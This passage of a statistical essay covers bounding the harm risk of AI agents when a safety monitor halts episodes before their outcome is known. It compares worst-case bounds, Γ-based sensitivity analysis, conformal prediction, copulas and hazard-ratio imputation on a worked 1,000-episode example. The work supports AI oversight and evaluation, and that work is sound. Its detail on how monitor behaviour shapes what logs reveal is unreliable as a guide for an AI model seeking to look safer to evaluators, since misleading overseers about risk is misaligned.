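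Their method makes good use of the fact that each case has only one true event time. An evaluator comparing two models therefore can't assume that a halted episode was harmless when scoring one model and harmful when scoring the other. Using the same harm time for both made the ranges for the differences between models only 8% to 20% as wide as the ranges from bounding each model separately.

### The case for an uninformative bound

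Defenders of this view can accept that the bound is often very low and reply that it accurately reflects the record. If a monitor halted 390 of 1,000 episodes and nobody knows what those runs would have done, the log is compatible with a 40% risk. Getting 10% from the same log requires an added assumption, which readers of the final figure may never learn about. Candès and colleagues make a similar point about prediction in general, writing that "wide intervals reveal a lack of knowledge and keep overconfidence at arm's length."

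Peterson's limits can also be enough to make a decision. In the original log, the limits are 1.0% and 14.5%. An evaluator who can tolerate a 50-step risk of 15% can approve the agent without settling any argument about the monitor. If she can tolerate only 0.5%, she can reject it, because the harms she observed already exceed that. Sampling error would widen the limits a little. Her decision depends on what she believes about the halts only when her tolerance lies between the limits.

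This defence is a convincing argument for reporting the limits, and Komiyama and Matsuda likewise recommend reporting theirs alongside the usual estimates. It is less convincing as a reason to report only the limits. The upper limit assumes the monitor never raised a false alarm, and the lower limit assumes it never stopped a dangerous run. An evaluator who has read even a few dozen of the halted transcripts will probably reject both assumptions and have reason to consider an intermediate one about how strongly danger influences halting.

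## The view that the influence of danger on halting should be bounded

Medical researchers also have to choose between assumptions they doubt and ranges too wide to use. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene than among men who didn't. The results probably differed because people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with. *Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Probability Weighting Estimators via the Percentile Bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) uses this example to argue for sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a conclusion would change if an assumption failed by a stated amount.

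For halted episodes, the stated amount can be a number Γ that limits how strongly the unseen time to harm can change the odds of a halt. If Γ = 1, danger has no influence on halting beyond what X records. If Γ has no limit, the evaluator again counts every halt as a harm. On this view, she should choose a value in between, state it, and report the lowest bound it allows.

### The marginal sensitivity model

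Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model in 2006. It uses odds, the probability of being halted divided by the probability of not being halted, and assumes that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of a halt given X and T) / (odds of a halt given X) ≤ Γ.

Suppose a monitor halts 20% of database tasks, which is odds of 0.25. With Γ = 2, the odds for database tasks with any particular T must lie between 0.125 and 0.5. For example, the monitor could halt between 11% and 33% of the database tasks that would cause harm at step 30.

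Most applications of the model concern medical treatments, but Zhao and colleagues also state it for missing outcomes, which is the form an evaluator needs. They note that Γ = 1 corresponds to outcomes that are missing at random given X, and that an infinite Γ allows any pattern of missingness. The model limits the strength of the connection between danger and halting without specifying its form.

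A limit on the odds also limits the weights. Let e be the probability, given X, that the evaluator observes an episode's outcome.

1. If she knew how that probability depended on T, the correct weight would be one over it. One over a probability equals 1 plus the odds against, so the correct weight is 1 plus the odds of a halt given X and T.
2. The odds of a halt given X alone are (1 − e)/e, or 1/e − 1, which she can estimate from the log.
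3. The model puts the odds given X and T within a factor Γ of that, so the correct weight lies between 1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e − 1).

For the database tasks, e is 0.8 and the weight lies between 1.125 and 1.5. At Γ = 1 both limits equal 1/e, the ordinary censoring weight.

### Robust weighted conformal prediction

In *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) built a conformal method on this model to predict a treatment's effect on a particular person, which is the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it. Nobody sees both outcomes, so the method has to predict the missing one from other people. If doctors give a drug only to patients in critical condition and don't record the condition, the treated patients' outcomes will be a poor basis for predicting how other patients would do on the drug.

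Their algorithm takes a value of Γ and works as follows, with the details adapted to a lower bound.

1. On the training group, fit a model that predicts the outcome, and estimate e for each value of X.
2. Give each calibration case with an observed outcome a score, as in ordinary conformal prediction, and calculate its lowest possible weight ℓ and its highest possible weight u.
3. Calculate the highest possible weight for the new case too, since its outcome is unknown.
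4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. For each k, add up the lowest weights of the first k cases, and divide by the same sum plus the highest weights of all the others, including the new case:

   F(k) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ) / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ + uₖ₊₁ + … + uₙ + u_new).

5. Find the first k for which F(k) is at least 1 − α, and subtract the score of that case from the new case's prediction.

The algorithm gives cases with high scores, where harm came early, as much weight as Γ allows and cases with low scores as little, so F(k) is the smallest share of the total weight that the first k cases could hold. Their share under the true weights is at least as large, so the bound is no higher than the one the true weights would give. Zhao and his co-authors had already proved a similar result for weighted averages, where the worst case also puts each weight at one of its two limits.

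If the true weights lie within their limits, the coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration cases and every distribution that satisfies the model, however bad the predictions are. The guarantee also covers an older model by Rosenbaum, which limits the odds ratio between any two cases with the same X and is stricter for the same Γ.

Jin and her co-authors tested the algorithm on simulated data in which an unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They used values of Γ between 1 and 5, made the factor's influence close to the worst that each Γ permits, and tried 500, 2,000 and 5,000 calibration cases with 4 or 20 covariates. Over 1,000 runs of each setting, the average coverage was above the target in every setting, often only slightly. Intervals that ignored the unrecorded factor by assuming Γ = 1 were not valid. This is good evidence that the method works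 when the researcher's Γ matches the true one. If her Γ is too small, the coverage guaranteed by the theorem falls below 1 − α by an amount that depends on how far the true weights are outside their limits.

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022) independently arrived at an equivalent algorithm in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*. They define the model directly in terms of the outcome, without assuming an unrecorded factor. This suits halting well, because the evaluator only has to bound how strongly what the monitor detected was related to T, and doesn't need to identify what it was.

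### From treatments to halts

A halted episode's time to harm is missing in the same way as an untreated patient's outcome under treatment. The probability of treatment corresponds to the probability of observing the outcome, and the patient's outcome corresponds to min(T, c₀), where c₀ is the cutoff from the weighted survival methods. An evaluator needs only half of the method, since she has to predict one missing quantity and doesn't have to estimate a difference between two outcomes.

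Searches in October 2026 found no paper that combines a Γ limit with conformal survival bounds under informative censoring, for AI agents or anything else. The searches covered only preprints and relied mostly on excerpts, so a published version may exist. For now, the combination is best regarded as assembled from published parts.

Several papers come close. Hu and Westling (2025), in *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes*, study survival times, but their two sensitivity parameters measure how strongly an unrecorded factor is related to treatment and to survival, not to censoring. They assume conditionally independent censoring and note that violating this assumption would also invalidate the usual estimate. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) applies Tan's model to survival outcomes, but it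 also addresses unrecorded influences on treatment and still requires a good estimate of the censoring process. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) allows informative censoring, but it bounds treatment effects, whereas an evaluator needs a bound on the time to harm in a new episode.

Yang and Zhao mention a forthcoming paper by Yi, Zhang, Tang and Wang with a finite-sample guarantee that holds when the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the outcome itself. There, each possible outcome has a specific weight, whereas Γ only limits the weight to a range.

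### Which episodes count as observed

To use the algorithm, an evaluator has to decide what "observed" means, and the choice changes the meaning of Γ.

She could keep the episodes with C ≥ c₀, which the monitor would not have halted before the cutoff. Candès and colleagues do this, and so does Bladt. Γ = 1 then means that, given X, the time to harm does not influence whether an episode reaches c₀ without a halt. This is the part of conditional independence that their weights rely on.

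But the log doesn't contain the halting times of episodes that caused harm. If a monitor always reacted promptly to harm, early harms would have no chance of being kept, and no finite Γ can describe that.

The alternative is to keep every episode with C ≥ min(T, c₀), meaning the evaluator saw either the harm or no harm up to the cutoff. Yang and Zhao use this rule in their related problem. The rule requires only the log, and a monitor's reaction after the harm no longer matters. The probability e is also easy to estimate, because the log shows whether each episode's outcome is known.

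Under this rule, Γ = 1 means that, given X, the evaluator is equally likely to learn the outcome whether harm would come early, late or not at all. Halts can be unrelated to danger without meeting this condition. Suppose a monitor halts 1% of running episodes at random at each step. An episode that would cause harm at step 2 has a 99% chance of reaching that step, but a harmless one has a 61% chance of lasting 50 steps. If nearly all episodes are harmless, Γ must be about 65 to describe this monitor exactly. Assuming Γ = 1 here errs on the safe side, because early harms are overrepresented among the known outcomes. Yang and Zhao make the same point about lower bounds on event times.

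An evaluator who wants Γ = 1 to mean random halting can set a limit at each step instead. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023) sets a separate limit for each period in which doctors decide on treatment, and *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) uses a similar model. For a monitor, the limit would apply to the odds of a halt at each step among episodes still running. The highest possible weight for an episode would be the product of the highest possible weights at each step before the harm.

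Suppose a monitor halts 13.5% of episodes at a constant rate over 50 steps, and Γ = 10 at every step. A harm at step 5 then has a weight of at most 1.12, because the monitor had little time to prevent similar harms. A harm at step 50 could have a weight of up to about 4.1. With a single limit for the whole episode, the maximum is 2.6 for both.

The stepwise version models time more realistically, but it can require very large values of Γ. If a monitor halts nine in ten dangerous episodes at the last step, the odds of a halt at that step are 9 for a dangerous episode, against about 0.003 for the average running episode, so Γ would have to be about 3,100. The calculations below therefore keep every episode with a known outcome and use a single Γ.

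### Γ in the 1,000-episode example

The evaluator knows the outcomes of 865 episodes, 10 with harm and 855 without. With no covariates, e is 0.865 and 1/e − 1 is 135/865, or 0.156. Each known episode therefore has a weight between 1 + 0.156/Γ and 1 + 0.156Γ.

She also knows that the 865 episodes have to stand for exactly 1,000, so the weights must add up to 1,000. In the worst case the 10 harmful episodes have the highest weight, and the 855 clean ones share what is left. The upper limit on the 50-step risk is therefore the smaller of

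1% × (1 + 0.156Γ) and 14.5%,

where 14.5% is the limit from counting every halt as a harm. (To be exact, the clean episodes reach their lowest weight at Γ = 85.5, and from there the limit creeps up towards 14.5% without quite getting there.) In other words, each harm that the evaluator saw stands for itself and for at most 0.156Γ harms that the monitor prevented.

| Γ | Upper limit on the 50-step risk |
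|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25.6 | 5.0% |
| 57.7 | 10.0% |
| No limit | 14.5% |

The true risk is 10%, so the true value of Γ is 57.7. An evaluator who chooses a lower value gets a limit below the true risk.

She can also start from the claim she wants to make and find the Γ at which it fails. Jin's group calls this the Γ-value, a kind of tipping point. The claim of 50 steps without harm fails only once Γ passes about 25.6 at α = 0.05, or about 6.4 at α = 0.02. Jin and colleagues prove that the evaluator can check every Γ before deciding which one to believe, with no statistical correction. If the true value is Γ*, the probability that the claim both holds at Γ* or above and is followed by harm within the 50 steps is still at most α.

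The 95% claim is false in this example, because harm comes within 50 steps in 10% of episodes. Yet its tipping point is 25.6, which sounds reassuring because it means danger could multiply the odds of a halt by 25 without overturning the claim.

The table's figures assume that the log has no sampling error. The algorithm described earlier is more conservative, partly because it allows for the new episode's own weight and partly because it doesn't require the weights to add up to 1,000. If the model predicts 51 steps for every episode, the algorithm can no longer support the 95% claim once Γ reaches about 20.

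Ignoring the total matters more when Γ is high. At Γ = 200 the algorithm would assign 29% of the weight to harm, including the allowance for the new episode, although only 145 of the 1,000 past episodes could have caused any. Jin and her co-authors have a second algorithm that uses the total, and the table shows its limit in large samples. They also show that, with covariates, the weights must add up correctly for each value of X separately. Using this constraint can narrow the range further, but they leave a procedure for doing so to future work.

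### Γ as a ratio of two risks

The odds ratio of 57.7 is the Γ that the harmful episodes require, and it equals the risk of harm among halted episodes divided by the risk among unhalted ones. Let p be the share of episodes that the monitor halts, a the share of halted episodes that would cause harm, and b the share of unhalted episodes that cause harm.

1. A share ap of all episodes is both harmful and halted, and a share b(1 − p) is harmful and unhalted. The odds of a halt for a harmful episode are therefore ap / b(1 − p).
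2. The odds of a halt for episodes in general are p/(1 − p).
3. Dividing the first by the second leaves a/b.

In the example, a is 90/135, or 66.7%, and b is 10/865, or 1.16%, so their ratio is 57.7. For the clean episodes, the ratio is 33.3% to 98.8%, or about a third, which requires a Γ of only about 3. Γ has to be large enough for both ratios, so it must be at least 57.7.

Yin's group and Jin's group both prove a general version in which the ratio is taken at each possible outcome, so Γ must be at least 57.7. If the monitor catches some harms more reliably than others, such as those at later steps, Γ has to be large enough for the harms it catches most reliably.

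The ratio shows what an accurate monitor does to a sensitivity analysis. The true risk is 10% in every row of the next table.

| Would-be harms halted | False alarms | True Γ | Upper limit if the evaluator assumes Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 45 | 9.5 | 6.6% |
| 90 of 100 | 45 | 58 | 1.5% |
| 99 of 100 | 45 | 589 | 0.15% |
| 90 of 100 | 300 | 14 | 2.9% |

Observational studies usually consider much smaller values. Jin and her co-authors went no higher than 5 in their simulations. They also analysed data on a programme meant to change students' attitudes to learning, to look for students it had helped. Only 20% of the students had a Γ-value above 1.05, and 7.2% had one above 2. The researchers regard values as high as 5 as strong evidence of a benefit.

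In 1959, Cornfield and his colleagues published the first formal sensitivity analysis, which examined some critics' suggestion that a genetic predisposition might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. According to Zhao and his co-authors, Cornfield's group calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the data, and it seemed unlikely that a gene could have such a strong effect. By the argument above, that ratio is a Γ of nine. By comparison, would-be harms in the example are 58 times as common among halted episodes as among unhalted ones.

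Developers build monitors to be linked to danger as strongly as possible, whereas a gene would be linked to smoking only by accident. An evaluator who uses the range of 1 to 5 customary in medicine therefore assumes that the monitor is mediocre. In the example, the true value would be 171 under Rosenbaum's model, which compares harmful episodes directly with clean ones.

### How better records lower Γ

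Γ measures only the influence of danger that X doesn't account for, so an evaluator can lower the true value by recording more. In the earlier version of the example, the monitor flagged 150 episodes and halted nine out of ten, regardless of whether they would cause harm. Among flagged episodes, two-thirds of the halted ones would have caused harm and two-thirds of the unhalted ones did, so the ratio is 1. Recording the flag therefore lowers the true Γ from 57.7 to 1 and makes the estimated risk exactly 10%.

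If the evaluator isn't sure that the flag fully explains how danger influences halting, she can bound the remaining influence within the flagged group. At Γ = 3, the risk then lies between 4% and 13%, a range that includes the true value. Without the flag, the same Γ gave an upper limit of 1.5%, which is below the true risk. Values of Γ that are customary in medicine may therefore be defensible if the log contains most of what the monitor reacted to. Sensitivity analysis then serves as a check on the censoring weights, and the result depends much less on Γ.

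A limit on Γ doesn't remove the need for positivity. If the monitor halts every flagged episode, the limits on the weights are infinite for any finite Γ, so Yin's group assumes that e stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

### Separate limits for each direction

Tan's model uses the same Γ to limit influence in both directions, but a monitor is supposed to err in one direction. *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (2025) allows the two limits to differ and to depend on the covariates. An evaluator could then let danger raise the odds of a halt by any amount, and assume only a limit on how far safety lowers them.

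That can be enough. If she is confident that the odds of a halt for clean episodes are at least a third of the overall odds, then the monitor must have halted at least 44 or 45 clean episodes. This leaves at most about 90 prevented harms and an upper limit of 10.1%. She has assumed only that the monitor raises a certain number of false alarms, and nothing about how well it detects danger. Such an assumption will often be easier to defend than a limit of 58 on the harmful side.

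### The risk of choosing too small a Γ

The guarantee of 1 − α coverage depends on Γ being large enough, and Zhao's group notes that we can't learn from the data how the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the outcome. An evaluator who assumes Γ = 3 in the example will find that the claim of 50 steps survives at α = 0.02, but its true miscoverage is 0.10. She has made the same error as someone who ignored informative censoring, and readers may trust her report more because it includes a sensitivity analysis.

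A critic could add that an honestly chosen Γ improves little on counting every halt as a harm. In the original example, the true Γ gives 10% and counting every halt as a harm gives 14.5%. If the evaluator doubles Γ to be safe, her result is just below 14.5%.

The criticism is fair for a precise monitor, but much weaker for one that raises many false alarms. With 300 false alarms, counting every halt as a harm gives 40%, while sensitivity analysis gives 10% at the true Γ of 14 and 19% at twice that value. Sensitivity analysis is therefore most useful where counting every halt as a harm is least informative, provided the evaluator has some basis for choosing Γ.

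### Estimated weights

The range for each weight depends on e, which the evaluator has to estimate. Jin and her co-authors prove that estimation errors reduce the guaranteed coverage only to the extent that an estimated upper limit falls below the true weight or an estimated lower limit rises above it. In their simulations, the estimated limits were sometimes far off, but the loss of coverage was often close to zero because the true weights usually lay well inside the range.

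Γ can thus absorb some estimation error only if it is large. If the evaluator of the 1,000 episodes estimated e as 0.9 when it was 0.865, she would need a Γ of 81 to allow the harmful episodes their true weight of 10. Zhao's group offers a version in which Γ covers errors in the model for e as well as the influence of the outcome. They warn that this may make Γ harder to choose, since one number has to cover both.

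Errors in the weights can be serious even when censoring is independent of the outcome given X. In one of Yang and Zhao's simulations, the subjects came from two regions with different censoring. Coverage was 83% when the weights did not account for this difference and 95% when they were estimated separately for each region.

### Few harms left to reweight

At the true Γ, each of the 10 observed harms has a weight of 10, so one more or one fewer harm moves the upper limit by one percentage point, as it does with ordinary censoring weights.

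Zhao and his co-authors handle sampling error with a bootstrap. They resample the data many times, find the worst case in each sample, and take a high percentile of the results. Jin's group instead subtracts a safety margin in its second algorithm, so that the bound has adequate coverage for all but a small share of possible calibration sets. The simplest version of the margin grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 865 known outcomes and 95% confidence, it is about 6 percentage points at Γ = 3. At Γ = 57.7 it is about 40 points, which would make the bound useless. The group used a tighter margin in its own experiments, but any method would still involve extrapolating from the same 10 harms.

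The worst case is a perfect monitor. If it halted all 100 dangerous episodes and 45 others, the evaluator would see 855 episodes without harm. Zhao's estimate is a weighted average of the observed outcomes, so it is zero for every Γ, as it is in every bootstrap sample. The conformal algorithm does slightly better because it allows for the new episode's own weight, but it would still support the 95% claim up to a Γ of about 260. The true Γ is infinite, since the risk among unhalted episodes is zero. An evaluator who judged the claim by its tipping point would consider it extremely robust, although one episode in ten would cause harm within 50 steps if nobody halted it.

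## The view that the dependence should be modelled directly

A limit Γ doesn't specify how danger influences halting, so it gives a range of risks. An evaluator could instead write down a joint distribution for T and C, with one number for how closely they are linked, and calculate a single risk for each value of that number. This makes fuller use of the halt times. She still needs outside grounds for choosing the number, because she can't estimate the dependence from the log alone. Statisticians specify the link either with a copula or with an assumption about what would have happened after a halt.

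### Copulas

Let S(t) be the probability that T is later than step t, and G(t) the probability that C is. These separate distributions don't determine how often both times are late in the same episode. A copula is a function K that joins them into a joint distribution:

P(T > t and C > c) = K(S(t), G(c)).

If T and C are independent, K multiplies its two inputs. With S = 0.9 and G = 0.8 at step 30, 72% of episodes would pass that step with neither harm nor a halt. If the monitor tends to halt dangerous episodes, harms and halts are concentrated in the same episodes and the share with neither is higher, up to 80%. A common choice is the Clayton copula,

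K(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ),

where θ sets the strength of the dependence. Values near 0 give independence, and θ = 2 gives a share of 75%.

Because θ has a different meaning in each family of copulas, researchers usually report Kendall's tau. For two episodes picked at random, tau is the probability that the one with the earlier T also has the earlier C, minus the probability that it has the later C. Tau is 0 if T and C are independent, 0.5 if the order agrees in three pairs out of four, and 1 if it always agrees. For the Clayton copula, tau is θ/(θ + 2).

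### The copula-graphic estimator

Zheng and Klein (1996), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*, showed that an analyst who knows the copula can recover the separate distributions of T and C from data like the evaluator's log. They had proposed a way of doing so, the copula-graphic estimator, a year earlier. Rivest and Wells (2001), in *A Martingale Approach to the Copula-Graphic Estimator for the Survival Function*, derived a closed formula for Archimedean copulas, which have the form

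K(u, v) = φ⁻¹(φ(u) + φ(v))

for some decreasing function φ with φ(1) = 0. The Clayton copula has φ(u) = u^(−θ) − 1.

Suppose the log contains N episodes. At a step where harm occurs, n episodes are still running and d of them cause harm.

1. The share of episodes with neither harm nor a halt is n/N just before the harms and (n − d)/N just after them.
2. Under an Archimedean copula, φ of that share equals φ(S) + φ(G).
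3. The harms change S but not G, so φ(S) rises by φ((n − d)/N) − φ(n/N).
4. Add up these rises over all the steps with harm up to t, and apply φ⁻¹ to turn the total back into a probability:

   S(t) = φ⁻¹( Σ [φ((n − d)/N) − φ(n/N)] ).

With φ(u) = −log u, which represents independence, this is the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

In an earlier example, 10 of 1,000 episodes caused harm at step 1. A monitor then halted 490, and 5 of the remaining 500 caused harm at step 2. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk was 1.99%. The Clayton copula gives the following.

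| Tau | θ | Rise in φ(S) at step 1 | Rise in φ(S) at step 2 | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.99⁻² − 1 = 0.020 | 0.495⁻² − 0.5⁻² = 0.081 | 1 − 1.102^(−1/2) = 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.99⁻⁸ − 1 = 0.084 | 0.495⁻⁸ − 0.5⁻⁸ = 21.4 | 1 − 22.5^(−1/8) = 32% |

The 15 observed harms are the same in both rows. With a higher tau, the 500 remaining episodes must be safer compared with the 490 halted ones, so each harm among the remaining episodes implies more danger. As tau approaches 1, the estimate approaches Peterson's upper limit of 50.5%, the share of episodes with a harm or a halt.

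Rivest and Wells proved that the estimator is consistent if the assumed copula is correct, meaning that it converges to the true S(t) as the amount of data grows. *Generalized copula-graphic estimator* (De Uña-Álvarez and Veraverbeke, 2013) extends it to data with a second, independent kind of censoring imposed by an administrator. Agent logs have this structure when an evaluator combines a monitor with a fixed step budget.

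### Scoring models under dependent censoring

*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2026) uses the copula-graphic estimator to measure how well survival models predict. The measure is a version of the integrated Brier score, the squared error that Komiyama and Matsuda also studied. This score is usually estimated with censoring weights. The paper instead uses the estimate of S(t) to replace each censored case's missing event time with the average event time among cases still event-free when that case was censored. It gives less weight to cases censored early, because their imputed times are the least certain.

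They first simulated data sets of 10,000 cases, about half of them censored, and gave their method the true copula. The usual score's error grew as tau rose, while the new score's stayed fairly stable. The new score also performed better when they gave it the wrong copula family or the wrong tau. However, its error was not always smallest at the true tau, because the score is biased slightly upwards and assuming too much dependence can offset that bias.

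They then used 12 real data sets of between 500 and 100,360 cases, on subjects such as cancer, intensive care and staff turnover. To know the true event times, they fitted models to the real data and drew new event and censoring times from those models. They created dependence by hiding some of the covariates. Averaged over five prediction models and ten repetitions, the new score's error was 12% to 16% smaller than the usual score's, depending on which covariates they kept. With all the covariates, the error was 0.089 for the new score and 0.101 for the usual one.

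The copula accounted for less than half of that gain. Imputing event times from a Kaplan–Meier curve reduced the error by 1% to 3%, and switching to the copula-graphic curve increased the reduction to between 4% and 8%. Giving less weight to early-censored cases produced the rest. The gain also varied between data sets. With all the covariates, the error fell from 0.156 to 0.090 on one data set and rose from 0.125 to 0.134 on another.

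The new score was often worse at choosing between models. On the intensive-care data, the usual score picked out at least two of the three best models in 33 of 40 trials, while the new one did so in 13. An evaluator who only wants to know which of several harm models is best may therefore do better with the usual score, provided its bias affects all the models about equally.

The method considers only two copula families, Clayton and Frank. Lillelund and colleagues accept that some error in the assumed copula is unavoidable and recommend reporting results for several plausible families and strengths of dependence. Komiyama and Matsuda object that the score measures accuracy against imputed event times instead of the true ones.

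Using a copula in the model but not in its evaluation is also a problem. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HACSurv, a model built to capture dependent censoring. Its developers tested it with a score that assumes independence, though they acknowledged that the score might be unreliable. An evaluator who fits a copula to her logs and then checks it with ordinary censoring weights would make the same mistake.

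### How well a copula describes a monitor

Two copulas with the same tau can give very different risk estimates. The next table applies three standard families to the 1,000-episode example, with the 10 harms and 135 halts spread evenly over the 50 steps. The true risk is 10%.

| Tau | Clayton | Frank | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 8.8% |
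| 0.9 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 11.3% |

To reach 10%, the evaluator would need a tau of about 0.96 with the Clayton copula, 0.93 with Frank and 0.85 with Gumbel. With the Clayton copula, a tau of 0.5 barely changes the estimate, even though it sounds like strong dependence.

Copula families differ in whether they link early or late times more strongly. Tau is an average over all pairs of episodes, and in most pairs here neither episode would cause harm or be halted within 50 steps. The log covers only the early end of both distributions, where the Gumbel copula links T and C tightly and the Clayton copula hardly links them. Lillelund and colleagues say the Clayton copula can represent early events that go with early censoring. That is true when the copula is applied to the probabilities that the two times have already passed. The copula-graphic formula instead applies it to the probabilities that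 they are still to come, so the strong dependence falls among late times. An evaluator who picks the Clayton copula to model strong early dependence could therefore end up modelling weak early dependence.

A monitor that fires just before harm is hard to describe with any of these families. In a dangerous episode, C is almost equal to T. In a harmless one, C depends on whatever causes false alarms, and there may be no halt at all. A one-parameter copula applies the same smooth pattern of dependence to every episode, so it can't make the dependence strong in dangerous episodes and weak in harmless ones.

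Tau is also a poor measure of how good the monitor is. If a monitor never raises a false alarm, every halted episode was about to cause harm, so the true risk equals Peterson's upper limit. All three families reach that limit only as tau approaches 1, so tau must approach 1 whether the monitor catches half of the would-be harms or nearly all of them. An evaluator therefore can't work out tau from a monitor's known detection rate, and it is hard to see how an overseer could estimate tau from experience.

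### The hazard after a halt

The Clayton copula has one property that an overseer could understand. An episode halted at step c would afterwards have 1 + θ times the hazard of episodes not halted by then. Other methods start from a statement of this kind, without the copula. Slud and Rubinstein generalised the Kaplan–Meier estimator in 1983 by making assumptions about T given C, and used the results to bound survival.

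*Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) assumes that the hazard changes by a fixed factor at the moment of censoring. For agents, the hazard after a halt would be δ times that of comparable episodes still running at the same step. The paper uses γ, the logarithm of δ. If δ = 1, halting is independent of danger given X, and if δ is above 1, halted episodes are more dangerous than comparable running ones. Nobody observes what happens after a halt, so the log contains no information about δ.

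For a chosen δ, the method fills in the missing harm times.

1. Draw a random sample of the episodes with replacement, and use it to estimate the hazard of running episodes given X. Starting from a new sample each time lets the results reflect the uncertainty in this estimate.
2. For each halted episode, multiply the estimated hazard after the halt by δ, and draw a random harm time from the result. If comparable running episodes have a 2% chance of harm in the remaining steps and δ is 50, the halted one has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.
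3. If the drawn time falls beyond the horizon, record the episode as harmless up to the horizon.
4. Analyse the completed data as if nobody had halted anything.
5. Repeat many times and combine the results.

Jackson and colleagues applied this to look for predictors of HIV infection among 821 women in Tanzania, using data from a trial of whether a herpes drug helps to prevent infection. The trial recorded 55 infections, but the analysis censored 165 women when they became pregnant and another 142 when trial staff lost touch with them. The censoring was probably informative, since unprotected sex can lead to both pregnancy and HIV. The researchers tried values of δ from 0.05 to about 22,000 and repeated the calculation 200 times for each. Younger women were at higher risk at every value of δ, but the evidence that drinking alcohol predicted infection weakened as δ rose.

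The method was also tested on 1,000 simulated data sets for each of several values of δ. When it was given the correct δ, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect of a covariate in 92% to 96% of cases. A standard analysis that assumed independence did about as well when δ was close to 1, but its intervals contained one of the two effects in only 66% of cases at δ = 20 and 10% at δ = 148. These results concern the effects of covariates, not the absolute risk that an evaluator needs, and they show the method working only when it is given the right δ.

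The factor can also differ between kinds of censoring. In a second analysis, Jackson and his co-authors changed the hazard only for the women who became pregnant and kept δ = 1 for everyone else. An evaluator could use δ = 1 for episodes that reached a preset step budget, a high value for episodes that the monitor halted, and perhaps a value below 1 for episodes that a user stopped because she already had what she wanted.

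### Choosing δ for a monitor

The table below shows how many halted episodes would have caused harm at each δ in the 1,000-episode example, again with harms and halts spread evenly.

| δ | Halted episodes (of 135) that would cause harm by step 50 | 50-step risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 7 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 31 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 52 | 6.2% |
| 260 | 90 | 10.0% |

A tenfold hazard implies that 128 of the 135 halts were false alarms, because running episodes cause harm so rarely that even ten times their hazard is small. An overseer with no opinion about δ may well have one about the middle column, because she can read a sample of halted transcripts and judge how many were heading for harm. This makes δ much easier to discuss than τ.

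A constant δ still misrepresents a monitor that fires just before harm. The hazard would be very high for a step or two after a halt and then low, because only false alarms would remain. With δ = 260 the model gives the right 50-step risk, but it places the prevented harms too late, often ten or more steps after the halt. At α = 0.05 the model's bound is about 31 steps when the correct bound is 26, so the true miscoverage is about 6% instead of 5%. Law and Jackson (2015), in *Time-to-event studies*, point out that the change in hazard can vary with time or apply only to some of the censored cases. Either option could describe the monitor better, but the evaluator would have to justify more numbers.

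The model also multiplies any error in the estimated hazard of running episodes, which here is based on 10 harms. A good monitor leaves very few harms to estimate from, and *Reference‐based sensitivity analysis for time‐to‐event data* warns that hazards are hard to estimate from very few events. The paper also advises caution with this kind of imputation when censoring is heavy.

### Changing the imputation distribution instead

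An evaluator can also alter the distribution of the missing times directly, rather than through the hazard. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference for Quantile Residual Life*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Of the 1,313 people they followed, 186 developed dementia and 1,127 were censored. They compared people with high and normal levels of amyloid, a protein linked to the disease. Their model draws an onset time for each censored person from a bell-shaped distribution, restricted to times after observation ended. To allow for informative censoring, they raised the variance of this distribution by 10% in one group and lowered it by 10% in the other, then did the reverse.

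People with high amyloid still had less time before dementia in every version Bae and colleagues tried, though in one case the 99% interval included no difference. The test was mild, and they note that their settings represent only a limited range of possible violations. A change in variance would also suit halted episodes badly, because it moves some imputed times earlier and others later. An evaluator worried about a monitor wants to know what happens if the harms come earlier, so she would do better to shift the whole distribution towards the halt.

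### From a model to a conformal bound

Either model can supply the harm times that conformal prediction lacks. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) describes an existing method that "de-censors" calibration data by estimating the missing survival times with the fitted survival model. The procedure below adds a range for the strength of the dependence. It combines published parts but is not a published method.

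1. Choose a range for δ before calculating any bounds, for example from 1 to 300.
2. On the training group, fit a model that predicts T and another for the hazard of running episodes.
3. For a given δ, draw a harm time for every halted calibration episode, and calculate its score as if that time were real. Repeat the draws many times and pool the scores, so that the bound doesn't depend on a single draw.
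4. Take the usual conformal quantile of the scores and subtract it from the new episode's prediction.
5. Do this for every δ in the range, and report the lowest bound.

A higher δ can only bring the imputed harms forward, which raises the scores and lowers the bound. The evaluator therefore only needs to calculate the bound for the highest δ in her range. In the 1,000-episode example, the claim of 50 steps without harm holds at α = 0.05 until δ reaches almost 70. It would fail with a range that went up to 300, which is the correct result because the true risk is 10%.

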